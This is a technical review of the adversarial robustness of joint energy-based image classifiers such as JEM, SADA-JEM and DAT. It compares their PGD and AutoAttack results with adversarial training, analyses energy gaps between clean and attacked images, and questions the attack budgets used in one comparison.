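The number of SGLD steps in training is the only setting whose effect on robustness a paper describes in any detail. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* reports that more steps significantly reduced robustness. Yet going from 5 steps to 20 raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% and made p(x) better at identifying images from other datasets, with the score rising from 0.91 to 0.98 for house numbers and from 0.82 to 0.95 for celebrity faces. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory behind JEM, because if adversarial examples are improbable images, the model that was better at detecting improbable images should have been more robust.

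The paper's explanation, taken from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, is that longer chains end at lower energies, closer to real photographs. Training raises the energy at those points, which makes it change more steeply around the photographs, whereas short chains leave it smoother there. Crum and colleagues found that longer training chains had the opposite effect, but their energy-based model cleaned images for a separate classifier, so the model's own sensitivity to small changes mattered less.

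The two methods that need no samples also suggest that the robustness comes from smoothness. Liu and Abbeel's classifier is trained without generated images, and Piland and colleagues' has no likelihood term, yet both were about as robust as JEM under PGD. This much robustness apparently does not require a good model of p(x). NG-EBM in particular does little more than flatten the energy around training images, much as a penalty on input gradients would.

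PGD results can't show whether that flattening makes a classifier harder to fool or only harder to attack with gradients. All four methods alter the logits in ways that could weaken the gradients PGD uses, and a fixed-step attack on the cross-entropy loss is sensitive to such changes. None of the four teams ran a gradient-free attack to check for severe masking, as Grathwohl and colleagues did for the original JEM. Without that check, the matching curves could reflect either the same real gain in each model or the same weakness in the attack.

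## Results under AutoAttack compared with adversarial training

The teams that developed JEM's successors ran all of the PGD tests on them. Other teams have since run AutoAttack on JEM, JEM++ and SADA-JEM, which reduces the concern that the attacks were too weak. All three scored below nearly every adversarially trained network in the same comparisons. The exception is JEAT, an energy-based form of adversarial training, which Jiang and colleagues put at 28.43% in L∞, below both SADA-JEM and JEM++. The ranking of the three joint models is much less certain, because JEM scores higher than SADA-JEM in the L2 results but far lower in the L∞ results. Neither set of results includes scores for VERA, ST-JEM, NG-EBM or the contrastive method of Liu and Abbeel.

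### Results in L2

In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used JEM and SADA-JEM as baselines for their method, which adds adversarial training. The table combines their CIFAR-10 figures with earlier ones from Augustin and colleagues, all at a budget of 0.5.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
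| Ordinary classifier, ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 0.0% | Augustin and colleagues |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.93% | Yin and colleagues |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% | Augustin and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 70.4% | Augustin and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.4% | 75.73% | Yin and colleagues |

Yin and colleagues also list JEM at 40.5%, without saying who measured it. They almost certainly took the number from Augustin and colleagues, whom they credit for JEM's scores in another table. The number also has one decimal place, while the neighbouring entries have two. So there appears to be only one independent measurement of JEM in L2, from 2020.

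That measurement looks sound. Augustin and colleagues attacked the pretrained JEM-0 on the full test set, giving each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks 100 iterations and five restarts. The final version of AutoAttack replaces most of the restarts with attacks that target each wrong label in turn. For two other networks tested with both versions, robust accuracy differed by only 0.1 and 0.4 points, so running the final version on JEM would probably also give a figure near 40%.

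JEM trails the best adversarially trained network by 35 points, partly because JEM uses a smaller WideResNet. It trails the adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 30 points. That gap is about the same when the perturbation budget doubles to 1.0, where JEM's accuracy is about 7% and the ResNet-50's is about 38%.

JEM is better compared with adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which also doesn't train on attacked versions of labelled images. ACET takes unrelated pictures, searches within an L2 distance of 1.0 of each for the point where the classifier is most confident, and trains the classifier to have low confidence there. Augustin and colleagues found that an ACET network kept about 52% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, with 94.1% accuracy on clean images. Both figures were higher than JEM's, although the network was a small ResNet-18. ACET had the advantage of a large set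 of extra images, but it also differs from JEM's likelihood term by limiting the search to a small ball and acting directly on the label probabilities. Training on other images can evidently make a classifier robust to attacks on labelled photographs, but JEM's method was less effective than ACET's.

### Results in L∞

Jiang and colleagues tested all three joint models in L∞ and compared them with nine adversarial training methods. Every network in the table is a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture JEM used.

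| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.10% | 0.06% | 0% |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 43.64% | 29.63% |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | not given | 41.06% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 7.28% | 4.28% |
| Adversarial training, lowest of nine (LBGAT) | 86.22% | 52.66% | 50.23% |
| Adversarial training, highest of nine (LAS-AWP) | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% |
| Adversarial training with a million generated images | 91.12% | not given | 63.35% |

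The last row weakens the main argument for JEM, which had been its high accuracy on clean images. The nine adversarial training methods score between 5 and 11 points lower than JEM on clean images. With extra training images from a diffusion model, adversarial training comes within two points of JEM's clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is 59 points higher.

Jiang and colleagues give a budget of 8/255 for training but don't state one for testing. Their JEM score implies that they also tested at 8/255, because Croce and Hein had measured 6.4% for JEM-0 at that budget and 42.6% at half of it. Augustin and colleagues had measured about 7% at 8/255. The difference of two or three points between Jiang and colleagues' score and the earlier ones could come from a different checkpoint, a different version of AutoAttack or a smaller set of test images. Because three teams measured between 4% and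 7%, JEM's weakness to L∞ attacks is the best-established result in this section.

The comparison probably contains at least one error. It lists 52.56% for AGR-TRADES, an adversarial training method, under both PGD and AutoAttack, and two different attacks are unlikely to give results that match to the second decimal. The repeated figure doesn't affect the lowest or highest of the nine AutoAttack scores, but it is a reason to check surprising entries against other evidence.

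### How much PGD overstated

SADA-JEM loses 14 points between PGD and AutoAttack, so roughly a third of the images that withstood PGD failed under AutoAttack. JEM loses only three points, but that is 41% of its PGD score. Excluding AGR-TRADES, the adversarially trained networks lose only 4% to 13% of their PGD scores, or between two and eight points.

PGD made the joint models look more robust relative to adversarial training than AutoAttack did. SADA-JEM trailed the weakest of the nine methods by 9 points under PGD and by almost 21 under AutoAttack. The four PGD tests in which new joint models matched or beat JEM may contain similar errors, which may vary in size between models. Models with similar results under PGD could differ more under a better attack, so PGD results are poor evidence that one joint model is more robust than another.

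The individual attacks inside AutoAttack help locate the problem for JEM. Croce and Hein give these results for JEM-0:

| Attack | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 42.98% | 7.19% |
| Auto-PGD, difference of logits ratio | 47.74% | 12.63% |
| FAB | 82.92% | 66.48% |
| Square Attack | 89.52% | 73.12% |
| All four together | 42.55% | 6.36% |

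Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack. The original PGD attack, which left about 20% accuracy at 8/255, is usually run on the same loss, so the loss probably doesn't explain why it was weaker. More likely causes are its fixed step size and its search for the smallest perturbation rather than the worst one within a budget. JEM-0's gradients were usable. Square Attack, which doesn't use them, left 73% of images correctly classified, so the model shows none of the usual signs of gradient masking.

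FAB did poorly because the copy of JEM-0 that Croce and Hein tested was slightly random, as shown by small changes in its clean accuracy from run to run. FAB changes an input only enough to reach the decision boundary, so even slight randomness can undo the change.

Nobody has published such a breakdown for SADA-JEM, so the cause of its larger drop is unknown. If cross-entropy Auto-PGD lowered accuracy only to about 43% and the scale-free loss lowered it to 30%, the cause would be the size of SADA-JEM's logits. If both lowered it to about 30%, the cause would be plain PGD's poorly chosen steps. One adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests had 71.4% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 37.5% under the scale-free loss, so the choice of loss alone can produce a larger gap than SADA-JEM's.

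### Why the rankings disagree

The results are hard to reconcile in two places. JEM leads SADA-JEM by almost 9 points in L2 but trails it by 25 in L∞. JEM++ scores nearly ten times as high as JEM in L∞, although Yang and Ji found the two about equally robust under PGD.

The JEM++ score of 41% is also hard to reconcile with the PGD results. If JEM++'s PGD curve lay close to JEM's, PGD had already reduced its accuracy to about 20% at 8/255. A stronger attack on the same network at the same budget can't leave accuracy at 41%, so either Jiang and colleagues tested a different network or the budgets differed.

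Model rankings can reverse between norms. Yin and colleagues trained two versions of their own model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the norm in the last stage of training. Under L∞ attacks, the L∞ version scored 57.9% and the L2 version 51.9%. Under L2 attacks, the L∞ version scored 33.4% and the L2 version 56.4%. But each version had trained against attacks in its own norm, whereas SADA-JEM did not train against attacks in either norm.

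SADA-JEM's two scores are also unusually close, at 29.6% in L∞ and 31.9% in L2. Augustin and colleagues measured seven CIFAR-10 networks with some robustness, including JEM-0, at the same two budgets, and each network's L∞ score was at most about half its L2 score. None of the seven had trained on L∞ attacks. Such training could well produce scores as close as SADA-JEM's, but nothing in SADA-JEM's training resembles an L∞ attack. This explanation would fit JEM++ slightly better, because its sampler clamps each component of the gradient separately, much as an L∞ limit would.

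The two teams probably tested different versions of SADA-JEM. The one in the L2 comparison has 95.5% clean accuracy and an FID of 9.41, which match the version trained with 5 SGLD steps. The one in the L∞ comparison has 96.03% clean accuracy and an FID of 17.38, and its accuracy fits the 10-step version. This makes the surprisingly good L∞ result harder to explain, because SADA-JEM's developers reported that more steps significantly reduced robustness, so the 10-step version should have been the less robust of the two.

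JEM does not use batch normalisation, whereas both of its successors, JEM++ and SADA-JEM, do. Batch normalisation could help them in L∞, but it would then have to help SADA-JEM in that norm and not in the other. Yang and Ji trained a JEM++ without it. Attacking that network would test this directly, but they published only its accuracy and image quality.

**The attack settings.** AutoAttack fixes almost everything except the budget, and JEM and its successors take pixel values from −1 to 1. Anyone who enters 8/255 on that scale without doubling it has run the attack at half the usual budget. The L∞ scores of the two successors look very much like half-budget scores:

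| | JEM | JEM++ | SADA-JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, budget 0.5 | 40.5% | no result | 31.93% |
| L∞ at 4/255, Croce and Hein | 42.55% | no result | no result |
| L∞, Jiang and colleagues | 4.28% | 41.06% | 29.63% |

Comparing the two models' scores with JEM's at 4/255 resolves both puzzles. JEM++ is level with JEM, as Yang and Ji found, and SADA-JEM is somewhat weaker than JEM, as it is under L2.

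Jiang and colleagues also trained a network in their own framework with only the adversarial classification loss, which they describe as standard adversarial training. It scored 62.96% under AutoAttack, more than seven points above the best of the nine specialised methods in their comparison, even though its training collapsed at epoch 41. Such a high score from the simplest method is also easier to believe if the attack used half the perturbation budget.

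This explanation is inferred from the pattern of results. The paper contains no direct evidence that the team attacked JEM on one scale and the later models on another, as the explanation requires. But it is the only one of the four that accounts for both reversals without further assumptions about the networks. It is also the easiest to check, because Jiang and colleagues have released their code. Until someone attacks JEM++ and SADA-JEM at a confirmed 8/255, their scores of 41% and 30% are weak evidence that better training made joint models more robust in L∞. If the budget was halved, their true scores at 8/255 are probably closer to JEM's.

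### EGC on ImageNet

Unlike JEM and its successors, EGC, a joint model from 2023, worked well on large photographs because it replaces SGLD with a diffusion model's training. It learns the gradient of log p(x) by minimising the Fisher divergence, as score matching does. EGC is therefore a partial test of the direction Grathwohl and colleagues proposed when they linked score matching to robustness.

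Yin and colleagues list EGC at 78.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 13.56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.0. Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image, this budget changes each value by about 1.7 brightness levels, compared with 2.3 for the budget of 0.5 used on CIFAR-10's smaller images.

| Model on ImageNet | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGC | 543 million | 78.90% | 13.56% |
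| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 26 million | 64.91% | 39.96% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-50-4 | 223 million | 71.25% | 45.86% |
| Adversarial training in L∞, ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.25% | 33.38% |

The network in the last row is the fairest comparison because it matches EGC's clean accuracy and, like EGC, was not trained on L2 attacks of this kind. Its robust accuracy is still about two and a half times EGC's.

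EGC's score is probably better than an ordinary classifier's, since Augustin and colleagues measured 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 3.5 on an easier version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. At this larger scale, as on CIFAR-10, joint training appears to give some robustness, and adversarial training gives several times as much. Poor generation can't be the reason for EGC's low score, because it generates far better images than JEM did, with an FID of 3.30 on CIFAR-10 against JEM's 38.4.

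### What AutoAttack can miss

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its scores, like those of any other attack, are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack also doesn't show how loose the bound is. A high score alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

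Their alternative starts from a large pool of attacks that each look for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. For every image they keep the smallest one that any attack found. Plotting the share of images still correct at each budget gives a curve they call the attack frontier. They then rate any attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

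Here A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the frontier. R is the area an attack would leave if it never succeeded, which is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. For example, if clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at 10 brightness levels, R is 9. If the area is 4 under the attack's curve and 3.5 under the frontier, the attack scores (9 − 4)/(9 − 3.5), or 0.91.

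Scionis and colleagues built small ensembles from this pool and tested them on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In L2, an ensemble limited to 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13 defences. In L∞, their ensembles did so on 10. JEM's 40.5% in L2 could therefore fall a little further. The frontier is only as good as the attacks in the pool, so a new attack could still lower it.

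Scionis and colleagues also object to testing at a single budget. When they moved the L2 budget away from RobustBench's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places. The budget matters when comparing joint models too. SADA-JEM is about three points more accurate than JEM on clean images but almost nine points less accurate at an L2 budget of 0.5, so a test at a small enough budget would favour SADA-JEM. JEM is two points more accurate than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on clean images but 30 points less accurate at 0.5, so the choice between the usual budgets doesn't change which of those two is more accurate.

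AutoAttack's most serious gap is in evaluating defences that process an image through many steps before classifying it, as Langevin refinement does. The highest robust accuracy for such a defence with an energy-based model had been 54.9%, which Hill and colleagues reported for their long-chain sampler against an attack that only approximated the gradient through the chain. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes the full gradient instead. It uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed, so that a long chain fits in memory. Under this attack, the robust accuracy of an energy-based defence with the same original score, evidently the one by Hill and colleagues, fell from 54.90% to 6.08%.

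That defence places its sampler in front of a separate classifier, so the result doesn't transfer directly to JEM. But it confirms the suspicion that the approximate attack had missed adversarial examples that existed, and it removes the strongest evidence that a long enough Langevin chain protects a classifier. It also makes a proper test of JEM-10 more practical, because ten refinement steps are a short chain by comparison and an attacker can now account for them without running out of memory.

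## Energy measurements on clean and attacked images

Joint models score lower on AutoAttack than adversarially trained ones. Several teams have tried to explain this gap by measuring the energies a network gives an image before and after an attack, and have found that these energies change less in more robust networks. It is harder to tell whether the smaller change causes the robustness or only accompanies it. The papers also use "energy" for two different quantities.

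The joint energy E(x,y) is minus the logit of one label, here the true one. The marginal energy E(x) depends on all the logits. Take a two-class image with logits (5, 3) whose true label is the first, and three attacks that each change the predicted label:

| Logits | Joint energy | Marginal energy | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), before the attack | −5 | −5.13 | 0.13 |
| (3, 5) | −3 | −5.13 | 2.13 |
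| (3, 9) | −3 | −9.00 | 6.00 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | −2.31 | 1.31 |

The joint energy rises in all three cases, while the marginal energy stays the same in one, falls in another and rises in the third. Only the marginal energy measures the image's probability under the model.

### Adversarial training read as energy-based training

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, set out to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. They started from the identity that cross-entropy equals E(x,y) − E(x). An attack that raises this loss follows the gradient

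∇E(x,y) − ∇E(x)

and so tends to raise the joint energy. Over 50 epochs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attacks consistently raised the joint energy and the weight updates lowered it again. The updates' effect on the marginal energy fluctuated around zero.

Zhu and colleagues argue that lowering the energy of attacked images flattens the energy around real data, just as JEM flattens it by raising the energy of its samples. To illustrate this, they moved a CIFAR-10 photograph in two random directions and plotted contours of its joint energy. In an ordinary classifier, the energy changed sharply around the photograph and was lowest some distance away. In the adversarially trained classifier, the energy was smoother and lower, although its lowest point was still slightly away from the photograph. These plots are weak evidence about robustness because an attacker chooses the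 worst direction in 3,072 dimensions, which two random directions will almost certainly miss.

Their own method, JEAT (joint energy adversarial training), works on the joint energy directly. It makes each adversarial example with a single step that raises E(x,y) alone. Leaving out the marginal term hardly weakens an attack: on an ordinary WideResNet at L∞ 8/255, the energy-only attack left 0.11% accuracy and the usual one 0.12%. JEAT then maximises the joint likelihood of the attacked image x* and its true label, using an SGLD sample x′ for the likelihood term. The loss is

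[E(x*,y) − E(x*)] + [E(x*) − E(x′)] = E(x*,y) − E(x′)

The marginal energy of the attacked image cancels, so each update lowers that image's joint energy and raises the sample's marginal energy.

JEAT reached 85.16% accuracy on clean images and 30.55% under 20-step PGD at L∞ 8/255. Zhu and colleagues measured 6.11% for JEM under the same attack. Jiang and colleagues later measured 28.43% for JEAT under AutoAttack. JEAT was therefore considerably more robust than JEM, though its clean accuracy was almost eight points lower, and it was still much less robust than models trained with ordinary adversarial training.

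That counts against the idea that a flatter energy means a more robust classifier, because JEAT had the flattest contours of the four classifiers plotted. Zhu and colleagues also computed the score-matching objective for the joint energy, which was 6.97 for an ordinary classifier, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one, 0.330 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT. They interpret lower values as a better fit to the data. JEM scores better than the adversarially trained classifier on this measure but is much less robust under attack. The objective combines the slope and curvature of the energy at the clean image, so it does not measure flatness alone, and it does not measure how the energy behaves a full perturbation budget away.

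### The contrastive account

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, derived a closer connection between the two kinds of training. Let f(x,y) be the logit of label y, x̂ an image drawn from the model, and ŷ a label drawn from the model's prediction for x̂. With gradients taken over the weights and averaged over the data and samples, the joint likelihood gradient is ∇f(x,y) − ∇f(x̂,ŷ). Adding and subtracting ∇f(x̂,y) gives their main equation:

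∇ log p(x,y) = [∇f(x,y) − ∇f(x̂,y)] + [∇f(x̂,y) − ∇f(x̂,ŷ)]

They call the first bracket the consistency gradient and the second the contrastive gradient. The contrastive gradient, averaged over ŷ, equals ∇ log p(y|x̂). If x̂ is an adversarial example, this is the update used in adversarial training. If x̂ is the clean image x, the consistency gradient is zero and the contrastive gradient is the update for an ordinary classifier.

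Adversarial training resembles likelihood training with PGD examples in place of model samples, which helps explain why robust classifiers can generate images. But the equation is exact only when x̂ comes from the model's own distribution, independently of the labelled image. A PGD example must stay within ε of that image, so Wang and colleagues call adversarial training a biased form of maximum likelihood.

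Standard adversarial training does not use the consistency gradient. Wang and colleagues connect this gradient with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the label probabilities of a clean image and its attacked version. That connection is looser, because following the consistency gradient raises the true label's logit on the clean image and lowers it on x̂. This would widen the difference that an attack creates, whereas TRADES penalises that difference. The derivation does not predict how robust either method will be.

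### Marginal energy under different attacks

A PGD step and an SGLD step both include the gradient of LogSumExp f(x), which increases p(x). An attack on the cross-entropy loss should therefore raise the probability the model assigns to an image while lowering the probability it assigns to the true label. Beadini and Masi (2023) observed such a shift in energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) tested for it with a range of attacks on an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*.

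PGD sharply lowered the marginal energy of CIFAR-10 test images and raised their joint energy. The marginal energy kept falling as the attack took more steps, even though the images stayed within the budget. Targeted attacks raised the marginal energy because they minimise E(x,t) − E(x), where t is the wrong label they aim for. FAB behaved like a targeted attack. Square Attack and attacks on the difference between logits hardly changed the marginal energy. In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) found that a single-step attack raised the marginal energy, although it uses the same loss as PGD. They suggest that one step approximates the maximisation too coarsely.

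These results weaken the case for using p(x) to detect adversarial examples. A defender who rejected images with unusually high marginal energy would accept PGD's images more readily than real photographs and would be unlikely to notice Square Attack's. PGD's images can still be far from real data, since their low energy reflects only the model's estimate of p(x). The network in this test was trained without a likelihood objective, so the shifts may differ in JEM.

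Mirza and colleagues also tracked the difference in marginal energy, E(x) − E(x*), during adversarial training, where x* is the attacked image. It stayed near zero until robust overfitting began, when a network still improves on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images, and then it fell steeply. Under TRADES it stayed almost constant. The follow-up examined a different failure, in which networks trained on single-step attacks lose all robustness to PGD within a few epochs, and found that the difference rose sharply. A large difference, positive or negative, can therefore accompany a failure of adversarial training.

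To explain TRADES, the 2024 paper rewrites its penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of label probabilities, in terms of energies:

KL = Σ_k p(k|x) [E(x*,k) − E(x,k)] + E(x) − E(x*)

Mirza and colleagues conclude that TRADES implicitly aligns the energies of clean and attacked images. The penalty's formula alone does not require this, because its two parts can cancel. If an attack changed the logits from (5, 3) to (8, 6), every joint energy and the marginal energy would fall by 3, the label probabilities would stay the same, and the penalty would be zero. Any alignment must come from how training with this penalty works in practice.

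Across eight published robust classifiers, with robust accuracy from 49% to 71%, both energy gaps were generally closer to zero in the more robust models. But four of the eight had been trained on additional real or generated images, which improves robustness by itself and could also have reduced the gaps.

### WEAT

Mirza and colleagues built a training method on these observations, called WEAT (weighted energy adversarial training). It multiplies the loss for each image by

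1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

An image with energy 0 gets a weight of 1.44, and one with energy −10 gets 0.10. The aim is to train less on low-energy images, which the paper reports tend to cause overfitting. One version applies the cross-entropy term to clean images, and the other applies it to attacked images. Both keep the TRADES penalty. The table gives averages over five ResNet-18 networks.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
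|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.43% | 45.37% | 20.99% |
| TRADES | 82.91% | 49.46% | 24.29% |
| WEAT, clean images | 83.36% | 49.02% | 24.88% |
| WEAT, attacked images | 81.00% | 49.75% | 25.63% |

On CIFAR-10, neither version differs much from TRADES, whose results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The gain on CIFAR-100 is clearer, but the follow-up attributes part of the benefit of such weighting methods to making the whole loss smaller, regardless of which images get more weight. WEAT weights images by the energy of the clean image, not by the energy gap between clean and attacked images, so its results are little evidence of whether closing that gap helps.

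### The gap in joint and adversarially trained models

Jiang and colleagues compared joint models directly with adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 image they took the difference in energy between the clean and attacked versions, then averaged over images:

| Network | Mean energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
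| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |

Among the models compared, a smaller energy gap between clean and attacked images always goes with higher accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that joint training narrows the gap without using attacked images, and that this explains JEM's robustness. They then designed a training method, EB-JDAT, to narrow it further.

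The paper doesn't specify which energy it averages. The accompanying plot shows the joint energy under 20-step PGD, so the averages are almost certainly of the joint energy too. If so, the gap is just the drop in the true label's logit.

Jiang and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that attacks push images off the data manifold into improbable, high-energy regions. But a high joint energy means only that the image and its true label are improbable together, which is true of almost any misclassified image. The marginal energy shows whether the image itself has become improbable, and in an ordinary network PGD lowers it. The table therefore does not support this explanation, even if the gap is related to robustness.

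### Cause or symptom

Five networks of three kinds are a small sample, and most of the pattern comes from differences between the kinds. Of the two adversarially trained networks, TRADES has a gap about 30% smaller but is only one percentage point more accurate. The difference between JEM and SADA-JEM is much larger, but the two may not have faced the same attack. SADA-JEM's AutoAttack accuracy of 43.64% is close to JEM's accuracy at half the usual budget, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues attacked SADA-JEM at half the budget. If so, its gap of 2.66 reflects a weaker attack as well as a different network.

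The joint-energy gap is also partly another way of counting successful attacks. Let r be a wrong label. The attack makes r overtake the true label y when

f(x)[y] − f(x)[r] < (fall in the logit of y) + (rise in the logit of r)

The joint-energy gap is the fall in the logit of y. Since PGD is designed to lower that logit, networks on which it succeeds more often will usually show larger gaps, whatever the reason for their weakness. The table omits the left side of the inequality, which is the true label's lead on the clean image. A network with a lead of 20 could lose 10 from the true logit and still classify the image correctly, while a network with a lead of 1 could fail after losing slightly more than 1.

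Raw energies are also hard to compare between networks because nothing fixes the scale of the logits. Dividing all the standard network's logits by ten would reduce its gap from 10.18 to 1.02, almost the same as the gap for TRADES. The network would still label every image as before, so the same adversarial examples would fool it. Dividing each gap by the true label's logit lead on the clean image would remove this dependence on scale and show whether JEM's gap is small relative to that lead.

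Rescaling proves that a small raw gap is not enough for robustness, but training a network to have a smaller gap might still give it features that are harder to attack. To test this directly, one could train otherwise identical networks with increasing penalties on the gap, control for the scale of the logits, and run AutoAttack at a confirmed budget. One set of networks should be trained with a penalty on only the marginal gap, without using labels on attacked images, and another with a penalty on the joint gap. If only the joint penalty helped, the benefit would probably come from teaching the network the right labels near training images, as adversarial training already does. If the marginal penalty helped by itself, the case for a smoother p(x) would be much stronger.

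The closest existing experiment to a causal test is by Mirza and colleagues (2025), whose Delta Energy Regularizer smooths the energy between clean and attacked images during adversarial training. They report that it prevents both kinds of overfitting and improves robustness under AutoAttack. This is better evidence that the energy gap affects robustness than the comparison of finished networks. But the regularizer was combined with training on attacked images, so the experiment does not show that a smaller gap would make JEM robust without such training.

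The same paper also gives a reason not to treat an energy pattern as the cause of a failure. Some training images had a higher loss than their supposed adversarial versions, and these training images moved to unusually high energies just before single-step training collapsed. With a modified attack, similar high-energy images appeared but training did not collapse. Mirza and colleagues concluded that distorted decision boundaries caused both the high-energy images and the collapse.

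## Joint models that add adversarial training

The best evidence that smoother energies help robustness comes from networks that were also trained on attacked images. Several joint models deliberately combine an energy-based term for the images with adversarial training for the labels. They are far more robust than JEM, but adversarial training alone would achieve most of that gain. Measuring what the energy term adds requires comparing each hybrid with the same network trained adversarially without that term. For DAT (dual adversarial training), this comparison shows almost no difference in robustness. Another hybrid, EB-JDAT, has a reported lead of more than ten points over published adversarial training, but its ablations suggest that the energy terms contribute little of that lead.

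### RATIO, Robust-JEM and AT-EBM

In 2020 Augustin and colleagues combined adversarial training with a second loss that, like ACET, lowers the classifier's confidence on unrelated images. They called the method RATIO. Around each unrelated image u, it searches for the point where the label probabilities are furthest from uniform, then trains the network to give all K labels equal probability there:

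L = L_AT + λ · average over u of [ max over u′ near u of CE(u′, 1/K) ]

L_AT is the adversarial training loss, CE(u′, 1/K) is the cross-entropy against a uniform distribution, and λ weights the second loss. RATIO is related to joint energy-based models but isn't one, because it doesn't model p(x).

Yin and colleagues report that RATIO had 76.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual L2 budget, compared with 75.73% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the two were nearly equal, at 47.74% and 47.78%. RATIO helped more with unfamiliar images. When an attacker altered CIFAR-100 images to raise the network's confidence, the network still assigned higher confidence to a CIFAR-10 image than to an altered one 75% of the time under RATIO and 64% of the time under adversarial training alone.

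Robust-JEM, by Rostislav Korst and Arip Asadulaev (2022), is a more direct hybrid that keeps JEM++'s likelihood term and SGLD sampler but uses adversarial training for the label term. Korst and Asadulaev observed that this made training more stable. Yin and colleagues list an FID of 41.17 for the model, slightly worse than JEM++'s, but no clean or robust accuracy.

*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) replaces both the sampler and the likelihood loss. Its method, AT-EBM, trains a network with a single output f(x) to distinguish real images from altered versions of unrelated images. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the output into a probability that the image is real, and −f(x) serves as the energy. PGD alters an unrelated image to raise f, with no limit on the total distance from the starting image. The weight update then lowers f at the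 altered image and raises it at a real one.

This resembles JEM's training, except that every PGD step has the same length. After n steps of length η, an image can be at most nη from its starting point, however steep the gradients are, whereas SGLD has no such limit.

PGD also adds no noise, so it depends on varied starting images to explore the space. Yin, Li and Rohde showed this on two-dimensional data. Training removed the false peaks, where the network gave high values to regions without data, when the starting points covered the whole area. When the starting points were all in one corner, some false peaks survived because PGD never reached them. For CIFAR-10, AT-EBM takes its starting images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger dataset from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. AT-EBM is trained without labels, so it has no robust accuracy to compare with a classifier's. It also needs an explicit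 penalty on input gradients to remain stable.

### How DAT trains a classifier

DAT applies the AT-EBM approach to a classifier with JEM's energies. Yin and colleagues combine three terms:

L = −log p(y|x_adv) − log σ(−E(x)) − log(1 − σ(−E(x_T)))

The first is the ordinary adversarial training loss on an attacked image x_adv. The other two form a binary cross-entropy loss, which rewards the network for giving a real image x low energy and a contrast sample x_T high energy. On CIFAR-10, one iteration works as follows:

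1. Run ten PGD steps from a labelled image to find x_adv, a point within an L2 distance of 0.5 where the classification loss is high.
2. Take an unrelated image and a random label y′, and move the image towards lower joint energy E(x,y′) for up to T steps of length 0.1. The result is x_T.
3. Compute the three losses and adjust the weights to reduce their sum.

With T = 40, the contrast sample can move 4 units, eight times the attack budget. T starts small and grows during training. Yin and colleagues also tried following the marginal energy, which needs no label, but training often diverged.

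The new loss removes a weakness of JEM's likelihood loss, which a network can keep reducing by raising the energy of samples that are already implausible. In DAT, the weight update depends on how well the network already separates the two kinds of image:

| Energy of the image | Push to lower a real image's energy | Push to raise a contrast sample's energy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
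| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

DAT multiplies the gradient from a contrast sample with an energy of 20 by about two billionths, so the sample barely affects the network's weights. JEM would multiply it by 1, whatever the sample's energy.

DAT trains in two stages because batch normalisation makes the joint stage unstable. The first stage is standard adversarial training, and an existing robust network can replace it. The second stage freezes the batch-normalisation statistics and trains on all three losses. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues took a network trained adversarially for 300 epochs and gave it 26 epochs of joint training. Nearly all of DAT's robustness therefore comes from the first stage.

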